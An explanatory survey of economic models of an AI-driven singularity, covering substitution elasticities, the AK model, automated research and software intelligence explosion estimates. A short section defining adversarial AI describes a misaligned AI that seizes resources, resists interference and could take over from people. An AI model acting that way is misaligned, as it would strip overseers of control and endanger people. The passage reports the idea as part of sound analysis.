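# Economic models of a technological singularity, and whether advanced AI would be adversarial

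## What a singularity means in economics, and what it would mean for AI to be adversarial

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which machines more capable than people take over technical progress and make it so fast that past experience no longer helps predict what follows. Economists use the word more narrowly, for economic growth that keeps accelerating. In the strict mathematical sense, it means output that becomes infinite within a finite time. Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, found very little about the idea in modern macroeconomics. A good deal has been written since, mostly about whether artificial intelligence (AI) could set off such growth. A separate question is whether AI that powerful would make people richer or act against them.

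A chart in *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, published in June 2025 by Wynne and Derr at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, a regional arm of the US central bank, covers most of the possible answers. It shows US gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything a country produces in a year) per person from 1870 to 2024, then extends it to 2050 along four lines. GDP per person grew by about 1.9% a year from 1870 to 2024, through two world wars, the Great Depression and the arrival of electricity and computers, and one line continues at that rate. Another adds 0.3 percentage points to productivity growth for ten years, the low end of a range from the bank Goldman Sachs. This raises GDP per person in 2050 by only a few thousand dollars, or about 3%, so the two lines show nearly the same future.

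The remaining two lines show the extreme cases. In a benign singularity, machines learn to produce everything and scarcity ends. In the other, machines overtake human intelligence, turn malevolent, and humanity dies out. Wynne and Derr call both lines hypothetical and see little evidence today for giving either much weight. Central bankers tend to consider a narrow range of outcomes. In a speech that the Philadelphia Fed (2026) posted, even the "high" AI scenario goes no further than long-run productivity growth noticeably above 2.25% a year.

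Output could grow explosively while wages fall, and an AI with no malice could kill everyone in an economy growing at 2%. Runaway growth therefore doesn't have to come with a happy outcome, or extinction with malevolent machines, as the Dallas chart pairs them.

### Terms from growth economics

A production function is a rule that gives total output for any quantities of inputs. The simplest version has two inputs, capital K (machines, buildings, computers) and labour L (people's work), so output is Y = F(K, L). Productivity is output per unit of input, measured either per hour worked or per combined bundle of capital and labour, and better technology raises it.

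In their survey *Economic growth under transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2020) assume that doubling all the labour and capital on Earth would double output, but doubling the capital alone would not. Tom Davidson, in a 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, imagines a world that keeps making laptops and handing them out. People get more done at first, but eventually nobody is left to use the extra machines and output stops rising. Ordinary investment therefore cannot drive growth for ever, but a machine that also replaced the laptop's user would remove this limit.

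The size of the difference depends on the elasticity of substitution, written σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If the price of machines falls by 1% relative to wages, firms use σ% more machines per worker. Left and right shoes have an elasticity of zero, since a spare left shoe is worth nothing. The elasticity between food and other goods is below one, so people spent a larger share of their income on food when it was scarce. The elasticity between factory-made and handmade goods is above one, so spending moved towards factory goods as they became plentiful.

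A standard production function with a constant elasticity is

Y = [(AK)^ρ + (BL)^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ,

and A and B stand for the productivity of machines and of workers. Set A, B, K and L all to 1, then multiply the machines by a hundred and leave the workforce alone. With σ = 2, output rises about thirtyfold. With σ = 0.5 it does not quite double, and a further million machines would not get it there, because the scarce workers hold everything back. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a later version of their survey, put today's elasticity between capital and labour at no more than one. Much of the dispute over AI and growth is about whether AI would push it higher.

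The labour share is the fraction of national income that goes to wages and salaries. In rich countries it has stayed near two thirds for a long time, with the rest going to owners of capital. Wages can rise even as the labour share falls. If output grew tenfold while the share dropped from 60% to 12%, total pay would still double, but the share going to owners of capital would rise from 40% to 88%.

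### Good's argument, and two different explosions

The idea of runaway machine progress is older than most of this economics. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good, a mathematician, wanted this to happen and thought human survival depended on building the machine early. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Nordhaus quotes the passage but ends the quotation just before that condition.

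Good's conclusion does not follow from his premises alone. A machine that can design a better machine might find each improvement harder than the one before. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, write the process as an equation for the machine's capability, A:

dA/dt = A^(1+φ).

If φ is above zero, the growth rate rises as capability rises, and capability becomes infinite at a finite date. If φ is exactly zero, capability grows at a steady percentage rate. If φ is below zero, the growth rate falls as capability rises, which happens when diminishing returns to research are strong enough. Because diminishing returns could prevent an explosion, Good overstated the case when he said one would "unquestionably" happen.

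An explosion in machine capability may or may not lead to an explosion in output. Aghion and colleagues divide work into cognitive and physical tasks and suppose that AI becomes unboundedly good at the cognitive ones. If production still needs physical tasks, the direct effect on output may be modest. As Nordhaus points out, consumers may love their iPhones but cannot eat what the phones produce. Output explodes only if the AI also finds ways to make physical work vastly more productive, and natural laws may limit how far it can do so. Aghion and colleagues give the example of thermodynamics, which limits the efficiency of power plants.

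Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects something close to this split. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes his main forecast that "growth stays at 5%/year and then everybody falls over dead in 3 ...". On that view, the danger would not show up in GDP figures beforehand.

Conversely, output could accelerate without machines becoming much cleverer, if they could build copies of themselves and do all the work of production, and if ordinary technical progress continued. Trammell and Korinek distinguish this case, in which machines replicate themselves, from the one in which they improve themselves.

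### What "explosive growth" means

Growth rates are easy to misjudge because growth compounds. An economy that grows at an annual rate g doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years.

| Annual growth | Years to double | Size after 15 years | Size after 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |
| 3% | 23 | 1.6 times | 2.1 times |
| 4.7% | 15 | 2 times | 3.2 times |
| 16.6% | 4.5 | 10 times | 46 times |
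| 30% | 2.6 | 51 times | about 700 times |

If annual growth rose from 2% to 4.7%, incomes would double in 15 years instead of 35. At 16.6%, they would increase tenfold in 15 years.

Forecasts also differ in whether they concern the rate of growth or only the level of output. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that widespread use of AI will raise annual world output by 7% over ten years. That is under 0.7% a year, and growth could return to its earlier rate afterward. The same paper quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks growth of 30% every year is possible by the end of the decade.

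Writers call several different things "explosive", and some of them are compatible with quite dull decades.

The mildest form is a lasting jump to a higher but constant growth rate. The Industrial Revolution was one such jump, which Trammell and Korinek say raised world growth from near zero to over 2% a year. Aghion and colleagues reserve the word "explosion" for cases where the growth rate never settles at a constant. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without bound but is finite at every date. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite at a finite date.

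Two hypothetical economies, both starting at 2% growth, show the difference. In the Type I economy, the growth rate itself rises by 3% each year, so 2% becomes 2.06%, and so on. Growth reaches about 9% after 50 years and 38% after a century, but output never becomes infinite. In the Type II economy, the growth rate is proportional to output, so doubling output doubles the growth rate. Output doubles after 25 years and reaches five times its starting level after 40, when growth is 10% a year. Life there would seem fairly ordinary for most of this time, but output becomes infinite in year 50.

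It is not always clear which type of singularity a forecast refers to. Aghion and colleagues interpret the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge as predicting a Type II singularity and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who names 2045, as predicting a Type I. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in July 2026 that the singularity was under way and described it as part of "one crazy exponential". But exponential growth has a constant percentage rate, so even very fast exponential growth is not an explosion of either type in the economists' sense.

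The other common definition is a threshold. *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (Davidson, 2021) defines explosive growth as world output growing by 30% a year, ten times the average growth rate since 1900. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses a stricter definition, in which annual world output must exceed 130% of its highest value in any earlier year. This rules out recoveries. If a catastrophe cut output from 100 to 70 and it returned to 100 the next year, growth that year would be 43%, but output would not have passed its earlier peak.

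An economy can meet one definition and fail the other, because a threshold measures how fast the economy grows, while the two types describe how its growth rate changes over time. Erdil and Besiroglu describe a model by the economist Robin Hanson in which growth rises from 4.3% a year to around 40%, roughly the pace at which computing improves. That economy passes the 30% threshold, although its growth rate doesn't keep rising forever. The hypothetical Type I economy above accelerates from its first day but takes about 92 years to pass the threshold.

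Nobody in this literature expects infinite output. Trammell and Korinek note that basic physics rules it out, as it does 2% growth continued forever. In the invented Type II economy, one day before output becomes infinite, it is about 18,000 times its starting level and due to double within twelve hours. Nobody could build factories, mines and power stations that fast. The equation omits construction time, land and energy because they mattered little at the growth rates it was based on, but long before year 50 they would matter more than anything it includes. By the time its output becomes infinite, the equation has stopped describing an economy, so that date is not a forecast.

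The earlier part of the path can still be useful. Davidson argues that every growth model applies only within limits and can be informative up to the point where it fails. He adds that some models produce growth above 30% without ever reaching infinity. This seems right, though it leaves open the practical question of whether the limits start to bind at 5%, 30% or 300% growth.

### What "adversarial" means

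Adversarial AI, in the broad sense, is AI that acts against human interests. People who worry about it can mean quite different things.

Some people use "adversarial" to mean that the AI wants to harm people. Wynne and Derr use it this way when they write of machines that become malevolent. They remark that this is a staple of science fiction, though scientists take the danger seriously enough to call for guidelines. This meaning assumes the most about the machine, which must be powerful and also care about people enough to wish them ill.

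An AI's goals can conflict with people's without any ill will on its part. Researchers call an AI misaligned if its goals differ from those of the people it affects. Yudkowsky's forecast ends with the world turned into paperclips, a stock example of an AI pursuing a goal that has nothing to do with people. The AI uses the material and energy they depend on, and resists interference because interference would mean fewer paperclips. Good's proviso about docility likewise concerned a machine that might not cooperate, rather than an angry one. Such a conflict could end in an AI takeover, in which decisive control passes from people to AI systems, whether the systems seize it or people hand it over gradually.

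AI could also compete with people for jobs and resources without having any goals. Firms buy machines because they are cheaper than workers, and any harm comes through prices. Trammell and Korinek consider a case in which production needs land as well as machines and workers, and land earns 5% of income. Full automation raises long-run growth more than tenfold. But if machines substitute perfectly for workers, and technical progress improves only the machines, wages fall because a growing stock of machines shares the same land.

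Wages rise in several of their other cases. They also observe that motor vehicles took over most of the work of horses without driving total spending on horses to zero. This comparison is less reassuring than it seems, because money spent on horses goes to their owners, and the horses that lost their work had no savings, votes or shares in car companies. Workers may have all three, so how competition with machines affects them depends a good deal on who owns the machines.

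## Growth when machines can replace workers

Davidson's world of ever more laptops is a simple version of the standard growth model, which Robert Solow published in 1956. Each year people save a fraction s of output Y and invest it in machines and buildings, while a fraction δ of the existing capital K wears out. The capital stock therefore changes by

dK/dt = sY − δK.

Suppose that technology and the number of workers L stay fixed, and that output is Y = K^(1/3) L^(2/3), which gives workers two thirds of income. Doubling the capital K then raises output by only 26%, but twice as much capital wears out each year. Eventually all saving goes to replacing worn-out capital, and growth stops. If people save 25% of output and 5% of capital wears out each year, this happens when the capital stock is worth five years' output. Doubling the saving rate to 50% would raise output by 41% before growth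 stopped again.

Real economies keep growing because technology improves. Trammell and Korinek put the improvement at about 2% a year in developed countries since the Industrial Revolution, mostly in forms that let each worker do the work of more people. Capital can then grow in step with this effective workforce. But investment can add machines, not workers, so labour remains the scarce input.

### Machines that make machines

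Now suppose machines can do anything a worker can. Output becomes Y = aK + bL, where a is what a unit of capital produces in a year on its own and b is what a worker produces. An extra machine adds the same amount to output however many there are already, because it doesn't need a person to run it. As capital accumulates, the workers' contribution becomes a negligible part of the total, and output approaches

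Y = aK.

Putting this into the equation for the capital stock gives dK/dt = saK − δK. Dividing by K gives the growth rate:

growth = sa − δ.

Economists call this the AK model. Capital and output grow at this rate indefinitely, with no new technology at all.

Saving is still 25% and wear 5%. If a = 1/3, new investment adds 8.3% to the capital stock each year, so after wear the economy grows by about 3.3% a year, close to the world average since 1900. If a = 1, it grows by 20% a year and doubles in less than four years. Both economies are fully automated and have no technical progress, so full automation alone does not determine the growth rate. The rate depends on how productive machines are at making more machines.

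Trammell and Korinek describe a as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. The count has to include the whole supply chain. A robot that assembles a copy of itself in a week would not give a = 52 if its parts came from mines, chip factories and power stations that took years to produce output equal to their own value. With a = 1/3, even an economy that saved all its output would grow by only 28% a year. At 25% saving, growth of 30% requires a = 1.4. Erdil and Besiroglu use figures for the US in 2019 that imply about 29 cents of output per dollar of capital, with the help of 180 million workers. A machine economy that only matched this ratio would grow by about 2% a year at the same 25% saving rate.

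Trammell and Korinek conclude that fully automating production "would dramatically raise the growth rate" unless a is very low or saving is negligible. They also expect a to rise, because once labour no longer limits output, developers have more reason to improve machines than to make workers more productive. If a started at 1/3 and rose by 2% a year, output growth would begin at 5.3%, reach about 14% after 35 years and pass 30% after 70. This is a Type I explosion, because output never becomes infinite. People who expect to be much richer might save less, but under the usual assumptions about preferences, saving could not fall fast enough to prevent the acceleration.

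### How close a substitute machines must be

Machines might replace workers well without replacing them perfectly. The constant-elasticity production function covers the cases in between. Growth depends on output per unit of capital, because this determines how much new capital each existing unit can pay for. With a weight of one third on machines and two thirds on workers, and B set to 1, it is

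Y/K = [⅓A^ρ + ⅔(L/K)^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ is again (σ − 1)/σ.

As capital accumulates, L/K shrinks towards zero. If σ is above 1, ρ is positive, so the term containing L/K vanishes and Y/K falls towards a floor of A(1/3)^(1/ρ), which corresponds to a in the AK model. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so the same term grows without limit and Y/K falls towards zero. Total output then has a ceiling that depends on the number of workers, as in the earlier example with σ = 0.5. If σ equals 1, the function has the same form as in the Solow example, where output has no ceiling but growth still stops.

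Growth by accumulation alone therefore requires an elasticity above 1 and a floor high enough for saving to exceed depreciation. With a saving rate of 25% and a depreciation rate of 5%, the floor must be above 0.2.

| Elasticity σ | Long-run growth if A = 1 | Long-run growth if A = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 3.3% |
| 5 | 1.3% | 14% |
| Perfect substitutes | 3.3% | 20% |

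With A = 1, growth continues only if the elasticity of substitution, σ, is above about 3.2. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that the threshold may be anywhere above 1, depending on the other parameters, and that machines need not be perfect substitutes for workers. Today's elasticity is at or below 1, so AI might have to raise it substantially to reach the threshold.

Trammell and Korinek use "transformative AI" for AI that makes capital a close enough substitute for labour to drive growth on its own. The claim that transformative AI speeds up growth is therefore partly true by definition. Whether AI able to do every job would meet this definition is an empirical question, and the a = 1/3 economy shows that it might do so with little noticeable change in the growth statistics.

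Machines could also multiply quickly in only one part of the economy. Trammell and Korinek consider a case in which machines build machines unaided, but producing consumer goods still requires workers, with an elasticity of 1. If capital earns a third of income in the consumer sector and the capital stock grows by 20% a year, consumption grows by 6.7%. With an elasticity below 1, the shortage of workers would soon limit consumption, however many robots there were. Trammell and Korinek report little evidence in the supply chains for robots and computers that such a takeoff has begun.

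Full automation might not require a sudden advance in AI. A robot that could do any job might at first be too expensive to buy. But as firms accumulate ordinary equipment, an extra machine adds less to output and an extra worker adds more, so the robot eventually becomes worth its price. In Trammell and Korinek's version of this argument, if equipment earns a third of income, this happens when capital per worker exceeds half the robot's price. US figures for 2019 imply about $390,000 of capital per worker, so such a robot would already have been worth buying for up to about $780,000 if it lasted as long as other equipment and cost little to run. Trammell and Korinek infer that fast growth from automation will probably arrive eventually, even if AI improves slowly. This assumes that someone can build a machine that does all human work at some finite price.

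### Putting numbers on the growth rate

Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001) divides the economy's inputs into labour, ordinary computers and all other capital, and counts computers that can do human jobs as labour. In the model, once these machines become worthwhile, growth rises from 4.3% a year to 45% (not 40%, as Erdil and Besiroglu report), and world output doubles about every 18 months. In a version with many types of job, computers go from doing a quarter of them to three quarters in four years, assuming, among other things, that output per person grows by 22% a year.

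In Hanson's model, general technology improves by 1% a year and the price of computers halves every two years. Hanson also assumes that doubling every input less than doubles output, so accumulation alone cannot sustain growth as it does in the AK model. Almost all the acceleration comes from cheaper computers. If their price stayed constant, Hanson's formula would give growth of 4.3% a year after machine intelligence, the same as before it. If the price halved every four years, growth would be about 25%. The model also ignores wear and lets new capital start work at once, which both raise the growth estimate, although its assumption of diminishing returns to all inputs together is cautious. If some jobs remained for people alone, so that the labour parameter fell from 0.25 to 0.05 rather than to zero, the doubling time would be 27 months instead of 18.

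Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka (2024), in *Hardware and Software*, replace the usual division between capital and labour with one between physical action and instructions. Their production function is

Y = F(X, S), with X = L + K and S = H + Ψ.

Hardware X combines human physical labour L with machines K, including computers. Software S combines human thinking H with computer programs Ψ. Hardware and software are complements, so production needs both, but people and machines can replace each other within each category. On this account, the Industrial Revolution replaced physical labour, but people still supplied all the instructions, so growth still depended on them. AI removes this limit because a firm can copy a program onto every computer it owns at almost no cost. Software then grows with the stock of computers, and output again approaches a constant times K.

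Full automation here includes high-level decisions. *The Economics of p(doom)*, which uses the same framework, counts the decisions of managers, politicians and generals among the tasks of production. If people still made those decisions, their slowness would hold back everything else.

Growiec and colleagues expect the automated economy to grow as fast as computing power, which they put at 20–30% a year. This is the weakest step in their argument. Computing power has grown that fast while costing little relative to the whole economy. Trammell and Korinek put US spending on information-processing equipment at less than 2% of GDP. An economy made up mostly of computers would have to pay for new ones out of its own output. If it saved 25% of that output and 5% of its capital wore out each year, it would grow at that pace only if *a* were between 1 and 1.4. The forecast by Growiec and colleagues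 also requires software to become a much better substitute for human thinking. For the US between 1968 and 2019, they use an elasticity of substitution of only 0.36 between human cognitive work and digital software, which they chose to match data on growth, the labour share and relative pay rather than estimating it directly.

Erdil and Besiroglu start from the price of a digital worker. Their economy has the familiar production function

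Y = A L^0.7 K^0.3,

but L now includes AI systems, each costing c dollars and doing the work of one person. Technology A is constant, and investors divide their money between AI workers and other capital in the proportions that give the fastest growth. With A set from US data, growth before wear is

1262 × s / c^0.7.

The value of c is based on an estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second and a price of roughly $15,000 for that much computing. With a 20% saving rate, growth is 30% a year, as in the AK model with a = 1.5.

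The result is sensitive to c. If each digital worker needs ten times as much computing, which is within the range of estimates for the brain, growth falls to 6% before wear, and Erdil and Besiroglu accept that explosive growth then looks unlikely at the prices they use. Their $15,000 figure excludes robot bodies. They mention industrial robots at around $100,000 each, and adding one to every digital worker would give growth of about 7%. The $15,000 also seems closer to a year's running cost than to a purchase price. On their figures, a chip that does the work of 1.6 people costs $60,000 over three years, including electricity. That is $37,500 per worker, which gives growth of 16%.

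Cheaper hardware would help. At the rate Erdil and Besiroglu cite, the price of computing halves about every two and a half years, which would bring $37,500 down to $15,000 in a little over three years. They also point out that AI software might eventually use computing power more efficiently than the brain. But both are forms of technical progress, so an argument that relies on them doesn't show that accumulation alone is enough.

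Growth also depends on how quickly capital wears out, and chips don't last long. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that if capital lost 30% of its value each year, the saving rate would have to double to 40%, a level some East Asian countries have reached. They call the effect of investment delays minor, but in their equations an average delay of one year cuts growth from 30% to 24%, and a delay of five years cuts it to 16%.

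Another objection is that more workers do not necessarily make people richer. Doubling both the population and the capital stock would double output but leave average income unchanged. Erdil and Besiroglu partly agree, but reply that just raising everyone to the living standard of a country's wealthiest residents would multiply output many times over without any new technology. This seems a fair answer for a while, at least for goods that a larger workforce can supply.

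Besides the digital workforce, they argue that automated research would reinforce growth, and that automating most tasks within a short period could cause a burst of output even if some tasks were not automated. After considering nine objections, they judge explosive growth this century about as likely as not if AI that can do most or all work arrives, and they consider a probability below 20% unreasonably low.

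### Land, energy and materials

Machines need ore, electricity and land. Growiec and colleagues assume that energy and raw materials are cheap and abundant enough never to limit production, and *The Economics of p(doom)* makes the same assumption about energy. If a natural resource were fixed in supply and hard to replace, it would limit the automated economy just as the number of workers limits the economy in Solow's model.

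How soon it did so would depend on the elasticity of substitution between that resource and machines. Trammell and Korinek's case, in which land earns 5% of income, assumes an elasticity of 1 and uses land to represent all natural resources. In the economy that starts with a = 1 and capital growing by 20% a year, capital growth slows to about 17% by the time the capital stock is ten times larger, and to about 13% by the time it is a thousand times larger. If technology is fixed, growth does eventually stop, but only when the economy is enormously larger.

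Even slow technical progress would keep this economy growing fast. A 1% improvement in technology raises output by 1%, which pays for 1% more machines, which raise output by another 0.95%, and so on until the total is 20%. Progress of 1% a year therefore supports long-run growth of 20% a year. Before automation, capital earns only a third of income, so each round adds much less and the same progress supports growth of only 1.5% a year.

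An elasticity of 1 is an optimistic assumption, however, because it allows machines to replace land and energy without limit. Trammell and Korinek note that estimates for energy are often well below 1 over short periods and rise over longer ones. *GATE* (2025), a model of gradual automation that holds general productivity constant, lets users choose whether to include an input that investment cannot increase.

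The planet has room for much more growth. Trammell and Korinek calculate that people use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the Earth's surface. Erdil and Besiroglu's figures allow a thousandfold increase in one passage and roughly ten thousandfold in another. Land looks tighter. By their count, towns and other built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. If output needed land in fixed proportion, it could grow 67-fold before every farm and forest was built over, which would take 16 years at 30% a year or nearly 130 years at 3.3%.

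Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that inputs of this kind are unlikely (a probability of 10–33%) to prevent explosive growth. Their totals suggest that the Earth could hold a much larger economy, but are weaker evidence that the economy could grow by 30% a year. The nearest precedent they offer is China, which sustained growth of around 10% a year and reached about 15% at its fastest. Machines would have to double that peak rate while also building the mines, power stations and chip factories needed to make more machines.

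## Growth when machines do the research

In the AK model, growth accelerates if technology keeps improving, but the model doesn't explain why technology improves. In practice, it improves because people do research. If machines did the research instead, better technology would mean more or better researchers, who would improve technology further.

### Diminishing returns

Suppose a fixed team works on one technology, S, such as the quality of AI software. Apart from a constant that sets the initial speed, its progress follows the earlier equation for a machine's capability, with −β in place of φ:

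dS/dt = S^(1−β),

where β measures diminishing returns to research, or how fast new ideas get harder to find as the technology advances. Each doubling of S multiplies the time needed for the next doubling by 2^β. The table follows three technologies that all start out improving at 10% a year.

| β | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 5 years | 2.5 years | 1.25 years | Infinite after 10 years |
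| 0 | 6.9 years | 6.9 years | 6.9 years | Steady exponential growth |
| 1 | 10 years | 20 years | 40 years | Growth keeps slowing |

A β above zero therefore prevents an explosion, which was the objection to Good's argument. But the equation does not fully represent that argument, because it keeps the research team the same size, whereas Good's machines would be the team.

Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, lets the number of researchers L change. The central equation is

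dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β).

Here A is technology, δ is a constant, and λ is at most 1 because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work. Many models of the time implied that a larger research effort would raise the growth rate permanently, as it does here if β is zero. Jones argued that the record of industrialised economies contradicts this. If β is above zero, steady progress needs a growing number of researchers. When their number grows at rate n, technology grows at λn/β. With λ = 1 and β = 3.1, for example, a research workforce growing by 4% a year produces technical progress of 1.3% a year. The number of researchers cannot grow faster than the population for ever, so growth in the very long run depends on population growth. That long run can be very distant. In later work, Jones finds that population growth explains far less than all of US growth over the past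 75 years.

AI could free research from this limit. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows how by assuming that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers C. Doubling the software's efficiency A then doubles the number of AI researchers, so L = CA and

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β).

Growth now accelerates if β is below λ, even if β is above zero. Progress can still explode as ideas get harder to find, as long as the supply of researchers grows fast enough to compensate, which is an extra premise that Good's conclusion needs.

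### How much machines must automate

Full automation may not be necessary. Aghion and colleagues consider an economy in which machines do a fraction m of the tasks in production and a fraction f of the tasks in research, while the number of people stays constant. If a 1% improvement in technology raises output by 1%, their condition for a Type II explosion becomes, in the notation used here,

f / ((1 − m) β) > 1.

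Better technology raises output, which pays for more machines, and some of those machines do research. If m, f and β are all one half, the left side is 2, well above the threshold. If β is 3.1, the same values of m and f give only 0.32, and machines would have to do about three quarters of the tasks in both production and research to reach the threshold.

In his annotated copy of the chapter, Jones marks the last step of Aghion and colleagues' proof as wrong. The result still holds, and Philip Trammell, who spotted the error, supplied a correct proof. ChatGPT 5.2 Pro produced another.

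The condition assumes an elasticity of 1 between tasks. With a lower elasticity, the tasks still done by people would eventually limit growth, and a singularity would require machines to do every task. Gradual automation could still raise growth to a faster but steady rate. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining research tasks each year, a fixed number of people can concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. With an elasticity of 0.5, automating 1% of the remaining tasks a year has the same effect as increasing the number of researchers by 2% a year.

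Aghion and colleagues also describe how an explosion could undermine itself. Suppose machines take the first step towards each invention and people must complete it. If new inventions replaced old ones almost immediately, nobody would profit from completing one, and innovation would taper off. This looks like one of the easier obstacles to remove, since governments already pay for research that earns no profit.

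### Software, chips and general research

A single β for all research hides large differences between fields. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, separate research on AI software, research on computer hardware, and general research that raises productivity in the rest of the economy. They call growth explosive if it is faster than exponential, which happens if

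f_Y + f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + f_A/((1−α)β_A) > 1.

Each f is the share of tasks that have been automated in goods production (Y), software research (S), hardware research (H) or general research (A). The labour share is 1−α.

The formula can be understood by tracing the effects of a 1% increase in effective computing power, the amount of work that all the AI in the economy can do. Software research effort rises by f_S%, which eventually improves software by f_S/β_S%. Chips likewise improve by f_H/β_H%. General technology improves by f_A/β_A%, which raises output and pays for more capital, which raises output again. The formula divides by the labour share to account for these further rounds. AI that produces goods adds another f_Y% to output. Better software and chips get more work from each dollar of computing, while higher output pays for more computing. The sum is the percentage by which effective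 computing power rises again as a result of the initial 1%. If it is above 1, each increase in effective computing power is larger than the one before.

The software and hardware terms form a technological feedback loop, in which research makes further research more productive. The other two form an economic feedback loop, in which higher output pays for more research. With β_S = 1, β_H = 0.2, β_A = 3.1 and a labour share of about 0.6, the terms have very different weights.

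| What machines take over | Contribution if fully automated | Share needed to reach 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Production of goods | 1 | 100% |
| Software research | 1/1 = 1 | 100% |
| Hardware research | 1/0.2 = 5 | 20% |
| General research | 1/(0.6 × 3.1) = 0.54 | Cannot reach 1 alone |
| All four equally | 7.5 | 13% |

Most of the 7.5 comes from hardware, because chips have improved a great deal for each increase in research effort. Without the software and hardware terms, the condition is the same as that of Aghion and colleagues, and machines would have to take over about 65% of both production and general research to meet it. Fully automating production alone gives the AK model, which grows at a constant rate and is therefore at the threshold. Fully automating software research alone also puts the economy at the threshold, so a slightly higher β_S would rule out an explosion and a slightly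 lower one would produce it.

In a simulation that Davidson, Halperin and colleagues calibrated to trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and 5% of the tasks in each other sector leads to a singularity within six years. The sum in that case is 1 + 0.05 + 0.25 + 0.03, or 1.33. If β_S were 1.5 instead of 1, the sum would be 0.99, just too small for an explosion. They find that the result holds despite bottlenecks between tasks if automation advances fast enough. The six years begin when software research is fully automated, and the simulation does not estimate when that might happen.

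### Software alone

An intelligence explosion driven by software improvements would need no new factories, so it could happen much faster than one that required more chips or robots. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* notes that experts disagree sharply about whether a software-driven explosion would happen.

Researchers at Forethought, an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describe the feedback with r, the number of times a technology doubles when the cumulative research effort on it doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1. In Jones's equation r equals λ/β, so β_S = 1 corresponds to r = 1 if λ is also 1.

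Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, estimate that r for software is around 1 or slightly higher, and that AI working on software alone would have about a 50% chance of making progress accelerate. They put the chance at 65% for chip design alone and at 80% for chip production alone, since twice as many robots can build twice as many robots. When the loops operate together, their values of r add up, like the terms in the condition above, so the chance rises to about 75% for software and chip design combined and to 90% for all three. These are rough judgements about technology, and they leave out regulation and any deliberate slowdown.

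*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) models the software case with computing power held fixed. Its central estimate of r is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. To see how wide that range is, suppose that when AI takes over all the research, software is improving fast enough to double in a year, and that λ = 1.

| r | Doubling time after a tenfold improvement | When software becomes infinitely good |
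|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 32 years | Never |
| 0.8 | 21 months | Never |
| 1 | 12 months | Never |
| 1.2 | 8 months | After 8.7 years |
| 3.6 | 2.3 months | After 2 years |

Near the threshold, growth looks fairly similar for a long time whether r is 0.8 or 1.2. Software improves tenfold within a few years in both cases, and whether it would go on to infinity matters little if something else stops it first. The outcomes at the two ends of the range of r are almost completely different.

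The size of the explosion also depends on how much software can improve before it reaches a limit. In an online discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a co-author called the estimates of that limit "especially speculative" and accepted that the range should be much wider.

AI research also uses computing power to run experiments, and *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines whether a shortage of computing power would block the feedback. In an example from Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, software progress can reach at most about 32 times its initial pace, however many AI researchers join in. This would still be a very large acceleration, but the ceiling could be lower if experiments and ideas were harder to substitute for each other.

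### More researchers or better ones

Jones-style models measure research effort by the number of researchers, so enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible for AI research because it would mean that some number of first-year computer science students could do better work than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

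Tadepalli therefore holds human staff and computing power fixed and separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work it does on those tasks per unit of computing power. Suppose a laboratory has 100 researchers and enough computing power to do the work of 900 more. Even if AI became able to do every task, total research effort could not exceed that of 1,000 people, because greater capability only spreads the same computing power over more tasks. If instead AI became infinitely efficient but could do only half the tasks, the 100 people would still have to do the rest. With Tadepalli's elasticity of 0.61 between tasks, total effort could then rise no more than about sixfold. A software explosion therefore requires both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough.

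Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year, combining the decline in computing needed to reach a given score on a science test with three estimates from the training of AI models. Research staff at leading laboratories has grown about 2.4-fold a year, so efficiency doubles 1.07 times for each doubling of research effort, barely above the required 1.

Capability returns appear to exceed the threshold by a wider margin. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures how long a task can be, in skilled human working time, for an AI model to complete it with a 50% success rate. This length has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of its growth to better software. If the lengths of research tasks are distributed like those of METR's 96 test tasks, each doubling automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. The resulting measure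 of capability returns is 3.45, again with a threshold of 1.

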